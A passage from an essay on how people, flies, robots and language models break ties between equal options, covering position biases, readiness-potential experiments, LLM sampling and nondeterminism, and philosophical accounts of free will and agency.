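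Their best evidence is that the preference for the middle option disappears when all the options are bad. They reanalysed an experiment in which people chose one of three faces or paintings. When the options were attractive, 26 people chose the left one, 44 the middle and 27 the right. When they were unattractive, 23 chose the left, 28 the middle and 45 the right. If people preferred the middle option because it was easier to reach, we would expect them to prefer it in both cases.

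This dispute matters for the distinction between picking and choosing because some apparent picks may be hasty choices. Someone who takes the middle can because her arm happens to go there is picking. But if she takes it because she assumes that shops put the best cans in the middle, she has a reason, even if she couldn't say what it is.

These biases also vary a good deal with circumstances. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) found that people preferred the rightmost of several equally good objects only in one particular spatial arrangement. Another team found a rightward bias in choices of athletic socks, but only among people in a hurry. People therefore have no single way of breaking ties that an engineer could copy into the robot.

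### Flies between two stripes

Percentages for a crowd don't show how each person picks. If shoppers choose 60% of items from the right, each shopper might go right 60% of the time, or 60% of them might always go right and the rest always left. To tell these apart, researchers have to watch the same individual pick many times, which is easier with flies than with people.

In a common fruit fly test called Buridan's paradigm, a fly with clipped wings walks on a round platform surrounded by water. Two identical black stripes stand beyond the water on opposite sides, out of the fly's reach. Unlike the legendary donkey, which stays stuck in the middle, the fly walks towards one stripe, turns back at the water, and heads for the other, often many times in a row.

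Some flies keep to a narrow path between the stripes, while others wander. Linneweber and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, traced part of this difference to a group of nerve cells that help a fly orient towards objects. These cells are wired differently on the left and right sides of the brain, and the size of the difference varies from fly to fly. Flies with more lopsided wiring aimed better at the stripes. Silencing the cells removed this link, and making the wiring more lopsided improved the flies' aim. The asymmetry seems to arise by chance as each brain grows, and flies don't inherit it from their parents.

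The study links asymmetry to how directly a fly walks, not to which stripe it visits first. Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, come closer to the robot's problem. They recorded the repeated left and right turns of exploring flies, and found that some individuals strongly favoured the left and others the right. Each fly kept its bias for life. These biases appeared even in strains whose members were almost genetically identical, and two left-turning parents did not have left-turning young.

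A fly like this resembles a robot that lists the left-hand charger first. The fly's tie-break is a lasting part of its body, though nobody designed it and the fly's genes don't determine which side it favors.

### Picking a moment to move

People can also face a choice between equally good moments to act, like the one al-Ghazali and his opponents discussed. In the 1980s the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet gave people a much smaller choice of this kind. They watched a fast-moving clock and flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it, without planning ahead. Then they reported where the clock's hand had been when they first felt the urge to move.

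Electrodes on the scalp recorded a readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that other researchers had discovered in 1965. It began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, according to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*. Many scientists inferred that the brain had decided to move before the person did, and that the feeling of deciding freely was an illusion. Libet himself thought consciousness still had a role, because a person could veto the movement.

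*The performance of mind* objects that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to move at some point, and only the exact moment remained open. Like the robot between its chargers, they had to pick among equivalent options, and the readiness potential, whatever it is, preceded that pick.

#### Noise that reaches a threshold

Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explained the readiness potential without any early decision. In their model, activity in the brain's movement areas, x, drifts up and down until it crosses a threshold, and then the person moves. In each short interval of time, Δt,

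```
change in x = (I − kx)Δt + noise
```

Here I is a steady push that comes from the person knowing she is supposed to move fairly soon. The term kx is a leak that pulls x back more strongly the higher it gets. Without noise, x would level off where the push and the leak cancel, at x = I/k. If the threshold is a little higher than that, x crosses it only when the noise carries it over. The general intention to move brings the brain close to the threshold, and the noise determines when the movement happens.

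This would explain why the activity seems to build up. Researchers find the readiness potential by averaging many recordings that all end in a movement. In the model, each recording ends when x reaches the threshold, and because x changes gradually, it has usually been rising for a while by then. Similarly, someone who measured a river only in the hours before floods would always find the water rising, even though it often rises without causing a flood.

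Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They set the three numbers in their model to match how long the participants waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the readiness potential of the 14 participants who had a measurable one.

They also tested a new prediction. In 150 further trials, a click sometimes interrupted the participants at an unpredictable moment, and they had to press a button as quickly as possible. If activity is always drifting, a click will sometimes come when activity is already near the threshold, and the person should then react faster. As predicted, before the fastest reactions, the electrical signal had begun to shift well before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for the click. The participants had agreed to say "coincidence" if a click came just as they were about to move, and the researchers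 excluded those trials.

Noise did not fully explain when people moved. They moved slightly more often when the clock hand was in the lower half of the dial, and those who had waited a long time on one trial tended to wait longer on the next. People can therefore favor some moments over others, much as they favor certain positions when choosing among identical cans on a shelf.

Schurger and colleagues suggest that noise may also settle which of two things a person does. If someone is somewhat hungry and somewhat thirsty, random fluctuations might lead her to choose a muffin or a cup of coffee. Aristotle's hungry and thirsty man would then be able to choose between food and drink without any special power of will. "Noise" here means activity that isn't directed at the task, and it could be entirely determined.

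#### Doubts about the noise

Schurger and colleagues said that their experiment showed only that the readiness potential could be noise. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) complicates that explanation. Participants waited for a signal that might be slow to come. In some trials they could skip the wait whenever they liked, and in others they skipped only when told to. Brain activity became more alike from trial to trial before the free skips than before the instructed ones, which suggests that some consistent preparation was taking place.

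Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*. They asked 36 people to press a button at their own pace, varied how predictable the results were, and concluded that the readiness potential reflects what the person expects to happen. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, researchers used brain activity to predict when a mouse would pull a lever for water, three to five seconds in advance. They take this as evidence that the activity is more structured than random noise.

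Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, conclude that the evidence for the noise account is so far only indirect. It is still a plausible account of how people pick a moment to move. Even if it is wrong, the rival explanations also describe ordinary events in the brain, and none of them involves a will breaking the tie.

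### When the choice matters

Libet's participants had nothing at stake, but most people who worry about free will are thinking of decisions that matter. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared both kinds of decision in the same people. Twenty participants rated 50 real charities and campaigning organisations from 1 to 7. They then saw 360 pairs of these organisations and pressed a left or right key for each pair.

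In half the trials, the participant chose which organisation should get a $1,000 donation, and a lottery at the end made one of these donations real. In the other half, both organisations would get $500 whichever key the participant pressed, so there was no reason to prefer either key. A pair was "easy" if the participant's ratings differed by at least four points and "hard" if they differed by one. The researchers analysed the results of 18 people.

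| Kind of trial | Average time to respond | Presses that matched the earlier ratings | Clear readiness potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, easy pair | 0.98 seconds | 54% | yes |
| Arbitrary, hard pair | 1.00 seconds | 49% | yes |
| Deliberate, easy pair | 2.13 seconds | 99% | no |
| Deliberate, hard pair | 2.52 seconds | 83% | no |

People usually followed their own preference ratings when the key press mattered, but when it made no difference they mostly ignored them and answered in less than half the time. The readiness potential appeared clearly only before the arbitrary presses, although people made the same finger movements in both cases. A later signal, which shows the brain preparing one particular hand to move, was the same in both.

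Maoz and colleagues explain this with an extended version of Schurger's model, in which one process accumulates noise and another compares the values of the options. The noise breaks the tie when nothing is at stake; otherwise the comparison determines the choice.

The slower responses in the deliberate trials might have hidden the signal, so the researchers compared each person's fastest deliberate decisions with their slowest arbitrary ones. The difference in the signal remained, and it also remained when they allowed for eye movements. In one of their six analyses, the evidence for the signal's absence before deliberate decisions was inconclusive, so they allow that it may only have been much weaker. They also warn that they have not shown that consciousness plays a larger role in deliberate decisions than in arbitrary ones.

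The hard deliberate trials are especially relevant to torn decisions. A person who rated two causes 5 and 6 was close to a tie, yet she didn't seem to choose between them the way she chose a meaningless key press. She still had a slight preference, though, and she usually followed it. No deliberate trial used causes with exactly equal ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise determines the choice when someone cares about the result and her reasons are balanced.

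### How a language model picks a word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program then turns the scores into probabilities. If z is a token's score and T is a setting called temperature, the token's probability is

```
probability = e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all the tokens)
```

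The program usually uses a pseudo-random number to draw one token according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text. The model then scores the possible next tokens.

Suppose someone asks a model whether the robot should go to the left or the right charger, and only the words "left" and "right" score high enough to matter.

| Temperature | Chance of "left" if its score is 0.1 higher | Chance of "left" if the scores are equal |
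|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | depends on the program |

A lower temperature exaggerates differences between scores but has no effect on an exact tie. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs skip it and take the token with the highest score. If two tokens share the highest score, the program needs another rule to choose between them. NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing, returns the first of the equal items. The model would then output "left" if that word came earlier in its vocabulary, just as the robot goes to the first charger in its list.

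Exact ties are more common than they might seem, because computers often store a model's numbers with little precision. In one popular 16-bit format, the numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.02 and 20.05 would both be rounded to 20 and tie.

#### Why the same prompt can get different answers

At temperature zero, a language model makes no random draws, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

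Part of the explanation is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds so many numbers that small discrepancies can still appear in its scores.

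A busy server processes many people's prompts together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the server does its additions, so the token scores for one person's prompt can depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. This can change which token scores highest only when the top two are almost tied. When it does, the model continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may change too.

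The company asked the large model Qwen3 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same.

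A language model can answer the same prompt differently without any physical chance. If the server received the same batch of prompts again, it would do the same calculations and give the same answers. What varies is the other people's prompts in the batch, which have nothing to do with the model's goals. A user sees only her own prompt, so to her the model seems to have gone either way in identical circumstances.

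#### Favourite positions and favourite numbers

Language models also have position biases. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 15 models compare answers written by other models in *Judging the Judges*, and collected more than 150,000 judgements. Many of the judges favoured an answer partly because of where it appeared in the prompt. The size of this effect depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers, and it was larger when they were nearly equal.

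Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. They moved products around a mock online store to separate the effect of position from that of the product. The agents strongly favored certain positions on the page, but the favored position differed between models and could change when a model was updated. Human shoppers in California and Japan also differed in which positions they preferred.

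Labels can matter as well as positions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they gave some letters, such as A, a higher probability than others before taking account of the answers. Switching the letters around could therefore change which answer a model gave. A donkey that saw no value in either number would face a tie between Chislenko's bales labelled "8713" and "8731", but such a model might give one of the labels a higher score.

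Asking a model to pick at random does not remove these preferences. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked several models for random numbers while varying the temperature, the range and the language of the request. The models often repeated the same few numbers, which varied with the model and the language. The paper attributes this to patterns in the human writing that the models were trained on.

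The formula for probabilities shows how this can happen even when the program draws tokens at random. Suppose a model is asked for a number from 1 to 10. All ten numbers are equally good answers, but 7 has a score 5 points above each of the others. At temperature 1, the program will produce a 7 about 94% of the time. A model that can run code can easily avoid this by calling a random number generator, much as a shopper might toss a coin.

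### What the likeness supports

The argument that the robot chooses freely depends on the claim that a person picking between equal options does nothing more than the robot. The experiments give this claim moderate support. The same general kinds of things seem to tip people's picks and a machine's: an option's position, a lasting bias in the body, or perhaps noise. A shopper who reaches for the nearest can is not obviously doing anything that a robot with a list of chargers couldn't do.

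These findings show only what makes some picks more likely, so they don't prove the claim. A person who took a can from the far left with her right hand went against the usual pattern, and nobody knows what determined her choice. Al-Ghazali could say her will did, but he would also have to explain why the will so often selects the item nearest the hand.

The tie-breaks also arise in different ways. The shopper's arm is part of the body she uses for everything else, and a fly's bias develops as its brain grows. A language model's preference for the letter A comes from its training, while the change from Queens to New York City came from the server's workload. The training bias belongs to the model in roughly the way handedness belongs to a person, but the workload isn't part of the model.

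We can also infer much less from this likeness about deliberate choices. In the donation experiment, when the money depended on which key people pressed, their own values largely determined the choice, and the signal that preceded their arbitrary presses was absent or much weaker. Someone who thinks that human freedom lies in weighing reasons can therefore accept that a robot and a shopper pick between identical options in similar ways. To compare people with machines on that point, researchers would have to study how each responds to reasons, and identical options are designed to give no reason to prefer one over another.

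## Why a determined choice can look and feel free

A user who asked Qwen3 about Feynman could not predict which birthplace it would give, although the server's calculations determined the answer each time. A shopper choosing between two identical cans similarly cannot predict which one she will reach for. She sees no cause for her choice, so it is natural to think that she could have taken either can.

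### Unpredictable and undetermined choices

A choice can be unpredictable to people watching or to the one who makes it. Both kinds of unpredictability depend on what somebody knows, but whether the choice is determined does not. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) explains that probabilities in a deterministic theory only measure our ignorance, so something can be unpredictable to us and still be determined.

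When the robot breaks ties with a pseudo-random formula, the stored number determines each turn, but an onlooker can't predict the next one. The robot can't predict it either, unless its engineer adds a routine that runs the formula in advance.

Suppose the engineer programs the robot to display which way it will turn before every tie, and then to turn the other way. The display will always be wrong, but a child who has seen this happen a few times can predict the turn.

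| How the robot breaks ties | Can an onlooker predict the turn? | Can the robot announce it correctly? | Is the turn determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | yes, after a few ties | yes, if it can read its own rule | yes |
| Uses a pseudo-random formula with a long cycle | no | only if it can run the formula early | yes |
| Does the opposite of what it announced | yes, after a few ties | no | yes |
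| Uses the light chip | no | no | no, if quantum events are truly random |

People can also be surprised by their own choices even when someone else can predict them. Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, recalls that he and his wife used to have lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as she always knew he would.

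### Turing on real and apparent free will

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but that a programmed computer's behaviour is "completely determined". He suggested that our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that we may really have free will although nobody can tell this from our behaviour. In the second case, even a machine that imitated a man perfectly would be "a mere sham". Turing did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities.

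In either case the machine would have to appear free, which Turing thought engineers could manage. They could make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but they wouldn't need to, because it is easy to design a machine that seems random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. As a young man, Turing had given physics a larger role. In a 1932 letter, which Aaronson quotes, he wrote that the will probably determines what atoms do in a small part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect.

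Turing's second way out is hard to accept, because if free will leaves no trace in behaviour, then nothing other people do is evidence that they have it, not even al-Ghazali's man eating one of his two dates. Turing also left out the compatibilist answer, that a determined agent can really be free. If that is right, a machine that imitated a person well enough might not be a sham.

### Hadley's clockwork tea drinker

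Hadley shows that a simple mechanism can make a machine look free. He imagines a fairground figure that accepts a coin, pours a cup of tea, and then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. The simplest version always drinks. A version with a couple of wheels inside could drink on every second coin and every seventh, but not on multiples of fourteen. It would drink after coins 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12 but not after coin 14, and an onlooker would need some time to work out the rule. Ten cogs with ten gear ratios each would give the figure ten billion internal states. A cog that changed the figure's behaviour once in 999,983 turns would make it seem almost spontaneous.

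Hadley claims that no conceivable test could distinguish an agent that makes undetermined decisions from a complicated automaton. His main reason comes down to a short argument:

1. Whatever an undetermined agent does in a series of choices, an observer can write it down as a list.
2. An engineer can cut that list into the rim of a wheel, with a tooth for "left" and a gap for "right".
3. A clockwork agent with this wheel will make exactly the same choices.
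4. Therefore no list of choices can show that the agent who made them was undetermined.

The argument is sound, and it applies to every tie that anyone has seen a person settle. Equally, no list of choices can show that an agent is determined.

Other kinds of evidence are still possible. It would help to restore an agent's exact earlier state and run it again. But nobody can do this to a person, and if the agent chose differently, the experimenter might simply have failed to restore some hidden part. Physicists believe that radioactive decay is undetermined because a well-tested theory implies it, not because lists of decays look random. Experiments on pairs of widely separated particles also rule out many kinds of hidden cause. Hadley replies that these experiments need extreme cold and isolation, which could not exist in our heads. But neuroscientists might still find another way to trace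 a decision back to a quantum event. His claim is therefore too strong if applied to all conceivable tests, though for now it is true of any test we could give to a shopper.

Hadley also imagines a rocket landing on Earth and a figure in a spacesuit climbing out. The figure could be a living creature or an automaton, and either could say yes if we asked whether it had free will. Hadley thinks people who deny free will to the fairground automaton but grant it to the pickpocket in the crowd are merely prejudiced, unless they have a test that they could also give to the visitor.

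### Why a decider can't skip ahead

Lloyd argues that a choice feels open to the person making it because deciders cannot, in general, know their decisions before they have made them. He defines a decider as anything that takes in the information it needs, processes it and produces a decision, which for simplicity is yes or no. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate this process, which would be true of human decisions if the brain obeys the known laws of physics.

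His proof adapts Turing's famous proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a forecasting program could take any decider and any question, and always say correctly whether the decider would answer yes, answer no or never answer.
2. An engineer could then use it to build a contrary decider. When someone gives the contrary decider a description of another decider, it forecasts how that decider would respond to its own description. It answers no if the forecast is yes, and yes if the forecast is anything else.
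3. Now give the contrary decider a description of itself. If the program forecasts yes, the contrary decider answers no. If the program forecasts no, or no answer at all, it answers yes.
4. The forecast is wrong in every case, so no such program can exist.

The robot that does the opposite of what it announces uses the same trick.

In this proof a decider may take as long as it likes, but real deciders have deadlines. A dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain point has to fight. Lloyd therefore sets a time limit and counts no answer by then as a no. This makes forecasting possible, because the program can run the decider until its time is up. But any method that works for all deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider it is forecasting. If it were always quicker, a contrary decider could consult it and give the opposite answer before its own deadline, and the contradiction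 would return. A decider that simulates itself to foresee its own decision does more work than if it just decided.

Lloyd thinks this is why most people believe they have free will. But his theorem is about methods that must work for every decider, and many individual decisions are easy to predict. An engineer can look at the robot's list and predict how it will break a tie. Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch from what he had eaten before, and he could have done the same. He still felt that anything was possible, so his feeling of freedom can't have come from the difficulty of predicting his choice.

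#### Four questions for a machine

Lloyd turned his result into a test that a person or machine gives itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partially?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last will probably believe that they have free will, while anyone who answers yes to all four is lying.

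A thermostat is a decider, but it has only two internal states and can't model anything. A phone's operating system does much better on Lloyd's test for free will. It decides which programs run and how much memory each program, including itself, gets, and it can't predict these decisions without running its algorithms. Lloyd thinks programmers could easily enable it to answer questions about its decisions, and that it could pass the test without being conscious.

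Lloyd designed the test to find out who believes they have free will, so passing it would not show that the phone has free will. He also admits that somebody could cheat by wiring a very simple device to answer yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions. A language model might give the same answers just because it had learned them from human writing.

### A determined machine that believes it is free

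Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, attribute the feeling of freedom to recognising that one has choices and must keep thinking to settle on one. They disagree with Lloyd, who attributes it to unpredictability. Blum and Blum seem to be right, because people don't feel free when they hiccup, even though they can't predict exactly when the next hiccup will come.

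Their example is a robot whose brain is a "Conscious Turing Machine". It lives in a deterministic world, such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Its brain contains many processors, which compete at every tick of a clock to put a piece of information on a small stage. The machine broadcasts the winning piece to all the processors, which makes that information conscious by Blum and Blum's definition.

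Suppose this robot has to make a move in chess. Different processors submit different moves, and the whole brain receives a broadcast that it has a choice. Further broadcasts prompt processors to work out and report what would follow from each move, until the robot settles on the one it thinks best. The state of its world had fixed that move long before, but the robot could find out which move it was only by computing, which takes time. Meanwhile it knows that it has at least two options and that it will take the one it judges best. Blum and Blum say that during this time the robot can "rightly claim to have free will".

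That is puzzling, because they define free will as the ability to violate physics. The robot is right to believe that it is comparing moves and that its own thinking will determine which one it makes, but it would be wrong to believe that the laws of its world leave both moves possible. So whether it is right about having free will depends on which of these it means by "free will".

In a tie, the robot's comparison would end without a winner, and some detail of the competition between its processors would have to settle the move. The robot might broadcast the result but not the cause. Blum and Blum note that so much of the robot's work is hidden from it that a decision can seem to come from nowhere, and that it can truthfully say it doesn't know why it made one. The people who chose among identical stockings were less accurate, because they denied that position had affected their choice.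 Ties may therefore feel especially free because the chooser's reasons don't explain the result, and what does explain it is hidden from her.

### From seeming free to being free

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that human will appears free because nobody can work out what a brain will do except by going through all its steps. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) quotes a reply by Selmer Bringsjord, who pointed out that a will can appear free without being free.

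Krumm and Müller add that the speed of a prediction can't matter to freedom, which is a problem for anyone who bases freedom on Lloyd's theorem. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One night a machine scans his brain and his apartment and sends the data to a computer locked in a safe. In the morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. When somebody opens the safe, the computer has predicted the omelette. It may have finished half an hour before he thought of his wife, or long after breakfast. If the prediction shows that John isn't free, it does so regardless of when the computer finished.

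Krumm and Müller think John should ask whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife to get the right answer. If every successful prediction must contain a copy of those thoughts, then in a good sense they are the source of his decision. Krumm and Müller suspect that most processes are like this, but they have not proved it. The robot's tie is not a good candidate, because anyone who has noticed that the robot always goes left in a tie can predict its turn without reproducing anything that happens inside it.

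#### Three ways to read the feeling

*Some considerations on Determinism and Free Will* (2019) treats Lloyd's result as explaining an illusion, and says that free will reflects our ignorance of ourselves. On this view, a person making up her mind is like someone watching a recorded football match without knowing the score. Either team seems able to win, but the result is already fixed.

Whether this feeling is an illusion depends on what exactly she feels. If she feels that the laws of nature allow either outcome, then determinism would make the feeling false. If she feels only that she hasn't decided yet and that her decision will depend on what she thinks, the feeling is true even in a deterministic world. The football viewer is different, because nothing the viewer thinks affects the score.

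Lloyd accepts that a compatibilist can take his result as support for free will. But compatibilists don't need a choice to be unpredictable for it to be free. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a different kind of drink in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he thinks the choice is still up to him. He also distinguishes free will from the experience of it, since an agent could in principle have either without the other. A compatibilist who agrees with him would judge the robot by how it makes decisions, even if it had no feeling of freedom.

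Libertarians will object that not knowing the future doesn't give anyone more than one possible future. A train passenger may not know which way the track ahead goes, but the train can still go only one way. This is a good objection to inferring that a determined machine is free because it seems free to itself. But the objection also weakens a common argument for libertarianism. If a determined machine could have the same sense that its choice was open, a person's sense that her choice is open isn't evidence that it is undetermined.

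### Unpredictability that goes beyond probability

Aaronson thinks free will requires a strong form of unpredictability, called Knightian freedom after the economist Frank Knight, though he does not think this is enough. A chooser has Knightian freedom if no device allowed by the laws of physics could predict the choice, or even give reliable odds, without destroying the chooser. In his view, science can investigate this part of free will but not the other part, whether the choice is "willed by you", because a sceptic could always say that God or a demon had really made it.

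By this standard, the robot with the light chip is no freer than the one with the pseudo-random formula, because an observer can give exact odds for its turns. Like many people, Aaronson thinks such randomness has nothing to do with freedom.

Aaronson suggests that a brain might pass the test if it amplified tiny quantum details left over from the beginning of the universe. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so nobody could read those details in advance without disturbing them. He is sceptical of the idea himself, but says that evidence could refute it by showing that human brains are as predictable as computers with random-number generators. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) makes a related proposal, in which the universe fixes some of its smallest details only when they are needed, rather than at the Big Bang. The paper concedes that unpredictable details are, in practice,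 no different from noise.

Aaronson considers a similar objection the most serious one to his proposal, according to *Quotes and Notes on Scott Aaronson’s “The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine”*. Suppose an AI is completely predictable except that it takes some of its input from a box with a gerbil inside. If nobody can give reliable odds for what the gerbil will do, the AI has Knightian freedom, but only because of the gerbil. Aaronson replies that an engineer could easily replace the gerbil without changing how the AI thinks, whereas the unpredictable part of a brain may be impossible to separate from the rest.

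If a gerbil broke the robot's ties, so that the robot went left whenever the gerbil ran left, nobody could give the odds, but the robot would have no more say in the matter than before. In Aaronson's reply, unpredictability therefore matters only when it is part of the agent's own thinking. Compatibilists will say that the thinking alone matters. Aaronson asks why we would still credit someone with free will if outsiders could predict everything she did and knew exactly what caused it. A compatibilist can answer that the causes may be her own reasons, as List's friends know when they predict his drink.

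### Whether anything seems free to the robot

The charging robot would fail Lloyd's test at the third question, because it can't model its own behaviour. It has a list of chargers and a score for each, but no description of itself as something about to choose. It can't predict its own turn, but a falling stone can't predict where it will land either, and nobody thinks the stone feels free. A decision can seem open to an agent because the agent can't predict it, but only if the agent can represent it as a decision. A simple robot may therefore look free to an onlooker without seeming free to itself. Its program marks both chargers as available, but McCarthy treated awareness of one's own choices as something more than that.

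An engineer could add a little of this awareness by having the program keep a record of its own state and use it to answer questions. If a technician asks which charger he can switch off, the record shows two options and no selection, so the robot asks him to leave both on. For the fraction of a second before it applies its tie-break, the robot represents its own choice as open, which is a very thin kind of apparent freedom. It doesn't follow that the robot feels anything, and Blum and Blum would probably say it had a feeling of free will only if its whole brain took part in the decision.

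The choice would stop seeming free to the robot if it knew too much about itself. If the record also included the rule "in a tie, I take the first charger on my list", the robot could work out where it was going as soon as it had the scores. Hadley predicts that an agent will develop the idea of free will if it can think abstractly but doesn't fully know how it makes decisions. A tie would seem open to the robot only if it knew that it had two options but not what would decide between them, like most shoppers reaching for one of two identical cans.

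## What ties show about agency in artificial systems

A machine can be an agent even if its options never seem open to it. In the broadest sense, agency is the capacity to act toward goals, and a bacterium that swims toward food may have it without any idea that it could do something else. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what more an agent needs. We can compare their definitions by imagining four very different machines, each of which has to reach one of two equal chargers:

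- A ball with a rechargeable battery inside rests on a narrow ridge, with a charging pad at the bottom of each slope. It rolls down whichever side it leans toward.
- A cart flips a coin, then drives to the left-hand charger on heads and the right-hand one on tails.
- The charging robot scores both chargers at 40 and goes to the left-hand one because it comes first in its list.
- A language-model agent has instructions to recharge. It reads a description of the two chargers and writes driving commands, which a program passes to its wheels.

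All four may finish on the left with a full battery. Someone who saw only this outcome could not tell which of them, if any, had gone there for a purpose.

### Improving one charger

An engineer can cut the right-hand charger's time from 50 minutes to 49 and send the machines off again. The robot now scores the right-hand charger at 41 and goes right, which shows that its course depends on what it will get when it arrives. Improving the left-hand charger would not test this, because the robot already goes there. A similar change showed earlier that the robot's two chargers had been equal.

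If the engineer made the right-hand charger ten times faster, the ball would still roll whichever way it leans, because it responds only to the forces on it at the moment. The cart would still go right about half the time. Loading the coin would send the cart right more often, but it would go right just as often with the loaded coin if that charger were broken.

The language-model agent should go right if it compares the charging times. But some models favour an option because of its position, especially when the options are nearly equal, so a one-minute difference may not be enough to change the agent's choice. The engineer can then cut the charging time on the right to 20 minutes. If the agent still goes left, the charging times probably have little influence on it.

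The tie alone could not have distinguished the robot from a machine built to turn left every time without scoring the chargers. When both chargers give the same result, whatever breaks the tie can't be a response to one result being better. The two machines would make the same choice on every trip until somebody improved the right-hand charger.

Several definitions of agency depend on how a system responds to consequences, not on how it breaks ties. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues consider this response the most important feature of goal-directed agents. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and he would probably leave it off if the grass didn't need water. They think a system's degree of agency depends on how many options it has, how much its actions affect, and how quickly and well it adapts.

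*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines "functional agency" by three abilities. The system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that representation changes, so that it does at least as well as before. The robot's list of distances and charging times is a very small representation of this kind, and the ball and the cart have none.

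### List's three conditions

List's definition of free will also has three parts. He assumes that a system has free will if it meets all of these conditions, and lacks it if it fails any of them:

- Intentional agency: the system can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and similar states are the "difference-making causes" of what it does.

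He thinks judges already rely on something like this. They hold a person responsible for a planned crime but not for harm done while sleepwalking, and they don't ask whether the criminal broke the laws of physics.

Under List's 2024 test, a system has free will only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains it best. The ball and the cart fail this test, and the robot probably does too. By August 2025, List required only "good explanatory reasons" to view the system this way. The robot may have a better chance under that wording, since "it wanted to charge" is a good short explanation of most of its trips. The language-model agent has a stronger claim to free will than the robot under either wording. For most people, "it went right because the right-hand charger was quicker" would be a far more useful explanation than a record of its billions of calculations.

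List's argument for alternative possibilities doesn't depend on ties, though they may seem to be the clearest cases. He points out that whenever we explain an action by someone's goals, we assume that they had several options, considered them and took one, even when one option was much better. Martin Luther is said to have refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church with the words "I can do no other". Dennett took this as a free act by a man who could not have done otherwise. List replies that Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values. Similarly, the robot still has two options when its scores are 41 and 40, even though it is certain to take the better one.

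#### What the robot controls in a tie

The third condition is the hard one to meet in a tie. According to List, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

1. Without that state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With that state, the agent would still perform the action in other similar circumstances.

The robot has no mental state in any rich sense, but we can treat its goal of charging as one. For the second condition, we can take the similar circumstances to be the same room with the robot's list reversed.

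| What the robot does | Would it do this without the goal of charging? | Would it still do this if its list were reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to one of two equal chargers | no | yes |
| Goes to the left-hand one of two equal chargers | no | no |
| Goes to the right-hand charger after the engineer improves it | no | yes |

The goal of charging is therefore the difference-making cause of the robot's going to a charger, but not of its going left. In the last row, the robot's goal and its record of the charging times together control which side it goes to. A critic could object that reversing the list changes the circumstances too much. But if we keep the list fixed to get the same turn every time, we are admitting that the list makes the difference. Being first in the list doesn't count as a reason in the program, so the order is not a belief or a goal.

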